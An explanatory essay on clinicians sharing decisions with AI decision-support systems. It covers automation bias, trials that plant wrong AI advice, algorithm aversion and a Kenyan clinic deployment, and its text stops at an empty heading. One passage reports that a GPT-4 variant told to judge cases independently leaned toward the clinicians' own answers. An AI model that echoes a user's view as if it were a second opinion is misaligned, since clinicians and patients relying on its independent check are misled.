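# Shared agency between clinicians and decision-support machines

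## What does it mean to share a clinical decision with a machine?

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician a diagnosis, prediction, alert or treatment suggestion. The idea predates the current excitement about AI. In 1972 de Dombal and colleagues described computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the British Medical Journal, and MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, followed a few years later. The software can now do much more, and far more clinicians have it open while they work.

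A recommendation is any machine output that bears on what to do next, including a risk score, a bedside alarm or the words "start antibiotics". The clinician can follow the recommendation or override it by deciding not to follow it, but either way it may still influence her thinking. Agency is shared when several parties, one of which may be a machine, contribute to a decision. Agency means the capacity to act for ends, and in the standard philosophical sense the capacity to act intentionally. The term "shared agency", as used here, leaves open whether the machine is an agent or only something that agents use.

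Matthias Braun, Patrik Hummel, Susanne Beck and Peter Dabrock frame the problem in these terms in *Primer on an ethics of AI-based decision support systems in the clinic* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2021), without assuming that doctors decided alone before the software came. A short companion piece, *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* (Braun, Hummel and colleagues, 2020), calls it an oversimplification to regard the clinician as the sole decision-maker even without AI, because clinician and patient are supposed to decide together. The machine therefore joins a decision that already had at least two parties.

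How often physicians share decisions with a machine depends on what one counts. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81 percent of physicians use AI in their practices. In the full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), that 81 percent is labeled "any awareness or use". It includes the 72 percent who have worked at least one AI application into their practice and another 9 percent who were unsure which applications their practice offered. So 72 percent is the better figure for use, and a good part of that is paperwork. The most common application is summaries of research and standards of care (39 percent), and only 17 percent of physicians use AI to assist with diagnosis.

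### One decision, taken apart

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself in response to an infection. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) use childhood sepsis to ask what kind of software doctors need. Suppose a child on a ward has a fever and looks unwell.

The clinician gathers data: temperature, blood pressure, blood samples, how the child looks compared with this morning. She forms hypotheses, such as early sepsis or a viral infection that will pass by itself. She weighs her options. Antibiotics now might save the child's life, but doctors who treat on suspicion also give many children drugs they do not need, and overuse breeds resistant bacteria. She chooses, and somebody, usually a nurse, acts on the choice. The clinician then watches how the child responds and continues,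 changes or stops the treatment. In practice, clinicians return to earlier steps, and several people may handle any one step, but listing the steps lets us ask which part of the decision a given system takes over.

### Four kinds of system

Rule-based software applies conditions that people wrote down in advance. For example, under the Phoenix criteria, the current international definition of sepsis in children, a child has sepsis if they have a suspected or confirmed infection and a Phoenix Sepsis Score of at least two. The score measures potentially life-threatening problems in the lungs, circulation, blood clotting or nervous system. A program can add up the points and raise an alert at two, and a clinician can check the sum by hand. But as Sokol and colleagues point out, "suspected infection" in practice means that a physician has ordered a microbiological test. The alert is therefore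 based partly on a clinician's own earlier suspicion.

A trained prediction model uses patterns that an algorithm finds in the records of many past patients, rather than rules written by people. The model predicts a patient's outcome from the outcomes that went with similar patterns in the past. Automated detection of diabetic retinopathy (damage that diabetes does to the retina) from photographs of the eye is one of the few clear successes that Sokol and colleagues name. Models that predict the onset of sepsis or the risk of death have had limited effect on actual care, partly because of what they predict. For example, whether a treatment will be continued in five days depends on what doctors do, so a model trained to predict this learns the doctors' habits, including their mistakes. Sokol and colleagues also describe two patients, one recovering and one getting worse, whose measurements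 are the same at one moment. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both, although one patient is ready to go home and the other will soon need intensive care.

A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language. OpenEvidence, a platform for US clinicians, is the obvious current example. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes how it retrieves material from a curated set of medical sources and composes an answer with citations. Unlike an alarm, it responds to whatever the clinician asks. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises an October 2026 study in JAMA that covered 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Of their queries, 51.9 percent concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment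 and management. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are least able to notice a bad answer.

The evidence on the quality of these tools' answers lags well behind their use. Developers and researchers have mostly tested them on hypothetical or exam-style questions. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) sought to fill this gap in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, using 620 real questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the Journal of Medical Internet Research, reports a dispute over whether general-purpose models outperform the specialised platform on benchmarks, and notes that independent data on whether either improves patient outcomes are scarce.

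Finally, some systems carry out tasks. They are essentially one of the other kinds with permission to write to the record, send a request or place an order. OpenEvidence has been moving this way too, according to *OpenEvidence Assessment*, an unsigned web page and so a weak source. It lists a feature from March 2026 that writes the rationale for a medical decision into the clinical note, and an integration from April 2026 that handles prior authorization (the insurer's approval of a treatment before it agrees to pay) from the prescription through to any appeal. Most of this is office work that follows a clinician's choice, but writing the rationale is more delicate, because that is where the clinician states her reasons.

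The table gives a rough picture of what each kind can take over. It describes capability, and hospitals often allow less.

| Step | Rule-based software | Trained prediction model | Large language model | System that carries out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Uses values that staff have entered | Uses values or images that staff have supplied | Uses the clinician's question and retrieves literature | Can request and collect patient data |
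| Form hypotheses | Flags a condition that meets its criteria | Estimates the probability of the outcome it was built for | Lists possible diagnoses | Depends on the software inside it |
| Weigh options | Only as far as the rule's writers did so beforehand | Can compare predicted risks | Sets out options with reasons and sources | Depends on the software inside it |
| Choose | Can name the action that the rule prescribes | Only if people attach an action to a threshold | Can name a preferred option | Can settle on an option if nobody has to approve it |
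| Act | No | No | Drafts text | Writes to the record, sends requests or orders |
| Follow up | Recalculates when new values arrive | Recalculates when new values arrive | Answers when the clinician asks again | Can monitor, repeat and escalate |

The row on weighing options hides a disagreement about what these systems are for. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI* defines decision-support systems as tools that help people with semi-structured, ill-structured or unstructured problems. Sokol and colleagues use "semi-structured" for problems with several workable solutions, each with its own advantages and drawbacks, where ranking them takes the decision-maker's own input as well as analysis. They complain that most predictive systems instead deliver a single "optimal" answer. They think "decision support" is a misnomer for such software, since its conclusion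 competes with the clinician's judgement and leaves her only to accept or reject it. Their argument is about design and does not measure what clinicians do, but it draws attention to a difference that the phrase "the doctor still decides" leaves out. A clinician who compares three treatments does more of the deciding than one who clicks "accept", although both make a choice.

### Right, wrong and too readily believed

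Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a system flags patients. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. A system can do well on both even when most of its alerts are wrong. For example, if 50 of 1,000 children have sepsis, a system with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent will flag 40 of the sick children and 95 of the 950 healthy ones, so fewer than one in three alerts will be correct.

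A clinician who works with such a system can err by dismissing a correct alert or by trusting the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard information that contradicts it. In the sepsis case, a doctor who sees no alert might discount a nurse's remark that the child has gone limp.

### Three ways of building the machine in

Braun and colleagues drew their classification from a 2018 review by Yu and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, which charts how information flows in ordinary practice and in three kinds of practice with software.

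In the conventional variant, the algorithm takes patient data and gives the clinician a statement to consider. In the integrative variant, the software can also request and gather patient data on its own, and it both shows the clinician its result and writes it into the electronic health record. In the fully automated variant, the system makes the decision with no clinical expert directly present. The review cites a trial of something close to this for one narrow diagnosis, an autonomous system that detects diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices.

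These variants cut across the four kinds of software. Which variant a system belongs to depends mostly on how the hospital connects it, and little on how sophisticated its algorithm is. The Phoenix score on a screen is conventional decision support. If a hospital connected the same score to the pharmacy so that two points released an antibiotic without anyone's approval, that simple sum would be a fully automated system. A very capable language model that only answers questions is still conventional decision support.

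Braun and colleagues liken the auxiliary use of AI to a stethoscope or an ultrasound device. The comparison fits in terms of control, since the clinician decides when to use the tool. It fits less well in terms of output, because a stethoscope gives her a sound that she has to interpret, whereas even a conventional decision-support system gives her an interpretation.

The integrative variant may be the easiest to underrate. The clinician still makes the choice, but she bases it on data the software gathered, and the next doctor to open the record finds the machine's result already in it. Classifying whole systems can obscure these contributions, which is a reason to follow Sokol and colleagues' advice and set the degree of automation separately for data acquisition, analysis, the selection of an action and its execution. A hospital might automate data acquisition and keep people in charge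 of the rest. At the moment of choice, a human "in the loop" approves each decision, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene.

### Three relations that change

In the *Primer*, Braun and colleagues argue that the machine alters dealings between everyone involved, and they go through them in pairs.

The main issue in sharing a clinical decision with a machine is authority. Ordinarily, the clinician guides the patient through the available care. A decision-support system adds to her knowledge, but it can also change her standing as the person who decides, because it shapes what she and others expect the decision to be. If the system shows that a child has a high risk of sepsis and she sends the child home, she has to explain a decision that she would not otherwise have had to explain.

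The machine's output becomes one more piece of evidence for clinician and patient to discuss. Shared decision-making requires them to relate the evidence to the clinician's experience and to the patient's preferences and worries. This is already hard with a laboratory result, and it is harder when the output contradicts what the clinician told the family an hour earlier and neither side can readily tell how good it is. Such systems are often opaque, meaning that users cannot see how or why they reached a particular output. Braun and colleagues expect clinician and patient to go back over their beliefs and intentions together until these fit again, which is demanding on a busy ward.

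The relation between patient and machine is new. Patients supply the data the system runs on and often help to train it, sometimes hoping for better care themselves and sometimes out of solidarity with others. The system in turn shapes their treatment. Braun and colleagues give the example of AI-triggered self-medication for patients who might otherwise not keep to their treatment. How direct the relation becomes depends on the type of system. With a conventional system, the clinician can still lead the conversation. An integrative system collects data from the patient with no clinician directly involved, and under full automation the patient faces the decision without a clinician. Braun and colleagues report disagreement over whether this gives patients more of a say or makes them more vulnerable. They worry most about people who do not know how a recommendation came about or whether the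 data behind it were biased.

### What an account of shared agency would need

Braun and colleagues' central question is therefore who is guiding clinical decision-making, in which ways, and on what grounds. Answering one part of this question does not necessarily answer the others. A doctor may formally guide the decision by signing every order, while the sequence in which a program lists the diagnoses determines which of them she considers. She may agree with a recommendation on good clinical grounds, or only because disagreeing would take twenty minutes she does not have.

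They do not claim to have the answer, but they say it needs a refined account of agency, and they name three things such an account has to do.

An account of a clinical decision shared with a machine has to identify all the agents involved. The clinician and patient are visible, but the people who designed, calibrated and refined the system also contribute to the decision, long before the patient falls ill.

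Any account of sharing a clinical decision with a machine has to define how the machine affects or makes decisions. Braun and colleagues mention that it may affect a decision, accelerate it, or perhaps be able to decide on its own, and these are quite different claims. An alert that brings a doctor to the bedside an hour sooner accelerates her decision without necessarily changing it. A risk score that leads her to treat rather than wait changes the decision, but she still makes it. A system that releases the drug without being asked makes the decision itself.

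Sharing a clinical decision with a machine also means reconsidering how much people can be presumed to know about how the system works. Having a human in the loop is a safeguard only if that person can tell a sound recommendation from a faulty one, and a patient's consent means little if she does not understand what she is agreeing to. Braun and colleagues think that clinicians often only partly understand why a system gave the output it did. Patients, who mostly lack both the clinical and the technical background, are even less able to judge that output, yet shared decision-making asks them to help do so.

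## How far do machine recommendations move clinicians?

A clinician who agrees with a recommendation might have reached the same diagnosis without it, so agreement alone does not show that the recommendation influenced her. Researchers therefore deliberately show clinicians wrong advice and count how many follow it.

### Planted errors

In the best-known example, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for suspicion of cancer, each shown with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Accuracy was lower at every level of experience when the suggestion was wrong, but the drop was smaller for more experienced radiologists. The least experienced rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when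 it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent for the moderately experienced and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for the very experienced.

A smaller study suggests that experience can sometimes fully protect readers from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) in 20 scans, once with the AI's markings and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without it. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers. The results also aren't directly comparable with the mammography figures, which compare scans that had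 right suggestions with scans that had wrong ones, rather than the same scans with and without AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment by Qazi and colleagues, who recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

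Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. The flawed-advice group's averages appear to include cases where the advice was sound, so the loss on the flawed cases was presumably larger. Because every physician had the 20 hours of training, the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that it was not enough to stop flawed advice from lowering accuracy.

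Neither Dratsch nor Qazi included a group that worked without advice, so their figures don't show whether a bad recommendation is worse than none. Some older experiments make that comparison. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians chose antidepressants, and the researchers compared their choices with those of experts. Accuracy was 35.7 percent with no recommendation, 29.9 percent with an incorrect one and 38.4 percent with a correct one. In this experiment, incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it, and only the drop was statistically significant.

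General practitioners diagnosing skin lesions did much better after correct AI advice and much worse after wrong advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) describes 50 of them who answered before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. In everyday cases with correct advice, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6 to 86.8 percent. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. The rise in confidence is worrying because a doctor who feels surer has less reason to check. Explanations may not prevent the harm. In an experiment reported by Physician's Weekly, a biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from a baseline of 73.0 percent, and by 9.1 points when it came with explanations.

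A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the system may have made the same mistake on her own. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant ran in all of them, but in some the physician could not see it. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 55.8 percent of cases if they could see it and in 38.8 percent if they could not. Much of the apparent deference was therefore shared error, and the remaining 17 points were not statistically significant (P = .09). Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the physician's top three from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. The comparison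 somewhat favors the assistant, since the unassisted physicians had no reference works. One of the researchers was also an employee of the manufacturer.

After their first trial, Qazi's group tried to help physicians notice bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

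The result is encouraging, but the interval includes very small effects, and without a group that received error-free advice, we can't tell how much of the damage the warnings undid. The researchers produced the traffic light by averaging the judgments of three other language models from different families, so the warning is itself a machine recommendation about whether to trust another. It can work only when the other models detect the error. They can probably detect a planted error more easily than a mistake that all the models make because they were trained on similar text.

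### When patients contradict the system

In practice, doctors see whether their patients recover, so over time they ought to notice when a recommendation is bad. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive, but in both groups 70 percent recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians saw the result immediately after each decision, so they could have discovered that the groups did not differ. They gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56 percent of those labeled less sensitive. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100.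 The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51.0 for the "less sensitive" group.

The physicians were therefore about right on the "low" patients and overrated the drug in the "high" ones. Their mistake is understandable, because their own choices made the label look true. At those treatment rates, one would expect about 65 percent of the "high" patients and about 48 percent of the "low" ones to recover, because more of the first group got a drug that worked. A doctor who remembers who recovered but forgets whom she treated will conclude that the AI was right. She will also have seen only about three "high" patients go without the drug, which gives her very little to compare with.

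That defense fails for the second experiment, where recoveries no longer matched the label. The 118 physicians could give patients a drug that had no effect. Whichever label patients had, 70 percent recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave the drug to 78 percent of the "high" patients and 37 percent of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the "low" ones, although the correct rating for both was zero.

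Vinas and colleagues themselves offer another defense, which is that doctors learn to work within established classifications and to depart from them only for strong reasons. These physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient history and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, so deference may have been sensible. This partly excuses their choices of whom to treat, but less so the ratings they gave afterwards, when they had 60 outcomes to judge from.

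It is less clear that the AI itself contributed much to the effect. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how they gave out the drug. The same researchers had earlier found a similar result with laypeople who were not told that the classification came from an AI. Perhaps any official-looking label would have the same effect. The distinction may not matter much to a hospital, since a system that sorts patients routinely produces such labels.

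### One hundred cases

Clinicians make errors when they follow wrong advice from a machine, but if the advice is usually right, they may still make fewer errors overall than they would without it.

Suppose a clinician and a system judge the same 100 cases. Both are right in 60, only the clinician in 10, only the system in 20, and neither in 10. Alone, the clinician is therefore right in 70 cases and the system in 80. Deferring to the system can change her score only in the 30 cases where exactly one of them is right. If she defers in half of these at random, on average she gains 10 of the system's 20 and keeps 5 of her own 10, which raises her score from 70 to 75. The hospital could truthfully report that doctors do better with the software, but the system alone would score 80, and someone who always chose correctly between the two would score 90.

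Let *p* be the share of the system's 20 good corrections that she accepts, and *q* the share of her own 10 right answers that she gives up. Her total is then

60 + 20*p* + 10(1 − *q*).

The clinician beats the system's 80 only if 2*p* − *q* is greater than 1. If she yields equally often whether the system is right or wrong, *p* equals *q* and her total is 70 + 10*p*. Yielding more often then brings her closer to the system's total but cannot take her above it. To do better than the system, she must have some idea of when it is right in a disagreement.

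| How she handles the 30 conflicts | Right answers gained from the system (of 20) | Own right answers kept (of 10) | Total right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Yields in half, at random | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Is never misled, but accepts only 8 good corrections | 8 | 10 | 78 |
| Always yields | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 16 good corrections and is misled 3 times | 16 | 7 | 83 |
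| Always chooses correctly | 20 | 10 | 90 |

Automation bias appears here as a high *q*. The opposite error, rejecting good advice, appears as a low *p* and can do as much harm. A clinician whom the system never misleads will still be less accurate than the system if she accepts only 8 of its 20 good corrections. An experiment that measures only how often clinicians follow planted errors would miss this problem, and she would get a perfect score.

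The sums count every mistake equally, but in medicine some mistakes are worse than others. With the feverish child on the ward, a missed sepsis and an unnecessary course of antibiotics would each count as one wrong answer. A hospital might reasonably prefer a clinician-machine pair that gets 78 cases right and misses no sepsis to one that gets 83 right and misses two cases of sepsis.

### Do clinicians and systems do better together?

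In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour for up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and half had only the usual resources. The researchers scored the physicians on three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on the same cases.

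Some physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues may never have got the 92 percent answer out of the model, so the trial does not show that they saw the right answer and ignored it. That figure comes from three runs of the model alone with a prompt that the researchers had worked on, and the interval around the model's lead over the unaided physicians runs from 2 to 30 points. Of the 50 physicians, 29 used such chatbots less than once a month or had hardly ever tried one. In terms of the invented example, the clinician cannot accept a correction that never appears on the screen, however open-minded she is. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, also cautions that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause.

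The same group's next trial had a more favorable result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, published in its final form in 2025, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how they would manage the patients in five written cases. Their answers were scored with rubrics that a panel of experts had agreed on. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about 119 seconds longer on each case. GPT-4 may have helped because a good management plan has many parts and a list reminds physicians of the ones they forgot. The physicians may also have scored higher because they spent more time thinking. The trial cannot separate these explanations, and the review adds that differences in the information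 supplied or in the scoring could also explain why the two trials disagree.

Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the combination outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, including ones outside medicine, and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination gained when the human was the stronger partner and lost when the AI was. Because the comparison is with the better partner, the finding doesn't show that collaboration makes things worse, as people sometimes claim. A doctor whose score rises from 70 to 75 when working with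 a system that scores 80 alone has improved, but the pair would count as a loss in this analysis.

Newer systems set a standard that is harder to meet. MIRA, which a German team described in Nature in June 2026, works inside a simulated hospital record, where it questions the patient, orders tests and writes a treatment plan. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, it found the documented diagnosis in 87.8 percent of 311 cases taken from real emergency records. Under the same conditions, four experienced specialists reached 78.1 percent, and a mixed group of residents and specialists reached 71.1 percent.

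The comparison was between MIRA and doctors, with no reported group of doctors who worked with it. We therefore know how often each was right, but not how often both were right on the same case. Whether a partnership could improve on MIRA alone depends on that overlap. If the specialists were right only in cases that MIRA also got right, they could add nothing to its 87.8 percent. If the two never erred on the same case, always choosing the correct answer between them would reach 100 percent. The published totals are consistent with both possibilities.

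### Good advice refused

Refusals are harder to study than planted errors, because a doctor may have good reasons for a refusal that turns out badly. Some evidence comes from *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), which tested PULSE, a language-model system that looks up medical literature, on 82 difficult endocrinology cases. PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 57.3 percent of cases, compared with 34.6 percent for junior specialists. Five junior specialists then diagnosed the cases again after seeing PULSE's output, and all of them improved. But when their first diagnosis was wrong and PULSE had suggested a different one, they reached the right diagnosis only 35 to 47 percent of the time.

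That range only loosely resembles the rate for the clinician in the table who accepts 8 of 20 good corrections. PULSE's first choice was wrong in more than two-fifths of the cases, so in some of these conflicts neither the specialist nor PULSE may have been right. Unlike her, the specialists also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for one of PULSE's mistakes.

The same thing happened to a small extent in Qazi's first trial. Physicians given error-free advice still named the wrong first diagnosis in nearly one case in ten. Some had not opened the recommendations, which also counts as refusing them.

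Psychologists call the general tendency algorithm aversion. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, it appears in 75 percent of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among people with a lot of expertise. In the mammography study, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors did. That could reflect better judgment, or a general distrust of the system that would also lead them to reject correct suggestions. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need the radiologists' answers with and without the system, both in cases where it is right and in cases where it is wrong. Few experiments collect all four sets of answers.

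### Before or after she has made up her mind

The evidence is mixed on whether making clinicians commit to their own view before they see a machine's recommendation stops the recommendation from spoiling their judgment.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared showing clinicians an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. They built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, compared it with the clinician's, set out where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticized both. Seventy clinicians worked on the same kind of cases that Goh's group had used, with the same scoring. Those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 percent and those who saw it second averaged 82 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the part of the score for the final diagnosis and next steps,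 the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Both groups beat the 75 percent that clinicians reached with conventional resources. Neither differed significantly from the AI alone, which scored 90 percent according to the preprint's abstract and 87 percent according to its results section.

These gains are much larger than those in Goh's diagnosis trial, and a structured exchange may well be the reason. The clinicians pasted the whole case into a system that already had instructions, so their scores didn't depend on skill at writing prompts. However, the 75 percent baseline comes from the answers the AI-second group gave before consulting the system, so some of that group's improvement could come from considering the case a second time.

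Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a more familiar result from a different experiment. Clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgment were noticeably more likely to defer to it. The researchers had expected this of laypeople but were surprised to see it so clearly in physicians.

The two findings can both be true. Suppose that seeing the advice first makes a clinician yield more often, whether the advice is right or wrong, so that *p* and *q* both rise. In the invented example, this raises her total because the system is right in two conflicts out of three. It would lower her total if she were the one who was right in two out of three. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI was better than the clinicians at these cases, so deferring to it helped. If the trial were repeated with errors in half the cases, seeing the advice first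 would probably hurt, though nobody appears to have tested this with that system.

Clinicians can still change their minds after committing to a decision. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians in a simulated intensive care unit prescribed fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, before seeing an AI's advice. They changed the dose afterwards in 105 of 228 trials (46 percent). This figure doesn't show whether they were right to do so. Their first prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same information, which suggests that there was no single correct dose for many of these patients.

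Clinicians can also influence the AI. Everett's group had told the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it leaned towards those answers. A clinician who asks for a second opinion in this way may get some of her own opinion back, along with confident commentary. Having the AI answer first avoids this but exposes her to its influence. Having both commit to an answer before seeing the other's would keep their initial answers independent, though it takes slightly more software and more of the doctor's time.

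According to the same summary of Liu's 52 studies, clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than pairs in which one party finished and then handed over to the other. This is some evidence that comparing the two views matters more than who goes first.

### Written cases and real patients

Nearly all of these experiments present cases on paper or on a screen, which affects the results in ways that a larger sample would not correct.

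By the time a case is written up, a doctor has already noticed, for example, that the rash was lacy, ordered the right blood test and left out an irrelevant complaint about the knee. These steps take much of the skill in diagnosis, and neither the clinician nor the system given the written case has to do them. Simulations like MIRA's are an improvement because the system has to ask for information. But the simulated patient could share only what the medical record contained, and doctors decided what went into the record.

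The planted errors are also far too common to represent everyday use. At the experiment's error rate of 30 percent, the very experienced radiologists' two accuracy figures combine to about 71 percent. If the system were wrong in 5 percent of cases and they responded to each suggestion as before, they would get about 80 percent right. The 80 percent figure may be too high, because people probably check a system less after seeing it be right for months, which an hour-long experiment cannot test.

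Studies that use invented patients also leave out much of clinical practice. A wrong answer harms nobody, no colleague objects, and no test comes back the next morning. *Do as AI say* (2021), which gave physicians right and wrong advice on eight cases over the web, acknowledges that such a tool captures little of the risk in a real decision and none of the discussion between doctors. These omissions could bias the results either way, since a doctor may be more careful with a real patient but may also be rushed because others are waiting.

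Few studies in this literature measure patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most reported benefits from teaming clinicians with AI, but that researchers had usually measured short-term performance on a task.

The strongest trials with real patients concern detection in images. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading, and reduced the reading work by 44 percent. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, software that marked suspicious spots in real time raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. These joint decisions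 work, probably in part because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it again, which is much quicker than checking a proposed diagnosis. Neither trial measured deaths from cancer. There is far less evidence of this kind for language models, although a trial in Kenyan clinics has begun to provide some.

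## What happens when they disagree in everyday care?

A physician in an experiment either accepts or refuses a machine's recommendation, and the researchers know which choice was right. In a clinic, she may follow only part of the advice, or read it after the patient has gone to collect the medicine, and often nobody learns who was right. Two studies at a chain of Kenyan clinics tracked such disagreements across thousands of ordinary visits.

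### A second reader for the notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer there, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

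*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's AI Consult system works. The clinical officer types her notes into the electronic record as usual. Whenever she finishes one of the main fields (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, medicines) and moves on, the record system sends what she has written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions contain a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of what counts as a serious problem. The model returns a color, a reason for the color and an action to consider. Green appears as a check mark, yellow as a bell she can open or ignore, and red as a pop-up she must acknowledge before she can continue, although she can leave her decision unchanged.

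The clinical officer therefore writes her notes before the system responds, so a red alert nearly always marks a disagreement, or at least a gap in the notes. Those notes are the model's only input. If she examined a child's ears but forgot to record it, AI Consult treats them as unexamined.

Njeri describes a case in which the arrangement worked well. She saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert suggested that she check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. She could benefit from the system without trusting it because she could test its suggestion immediately with a stethoscope.

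### Did the patients do better?

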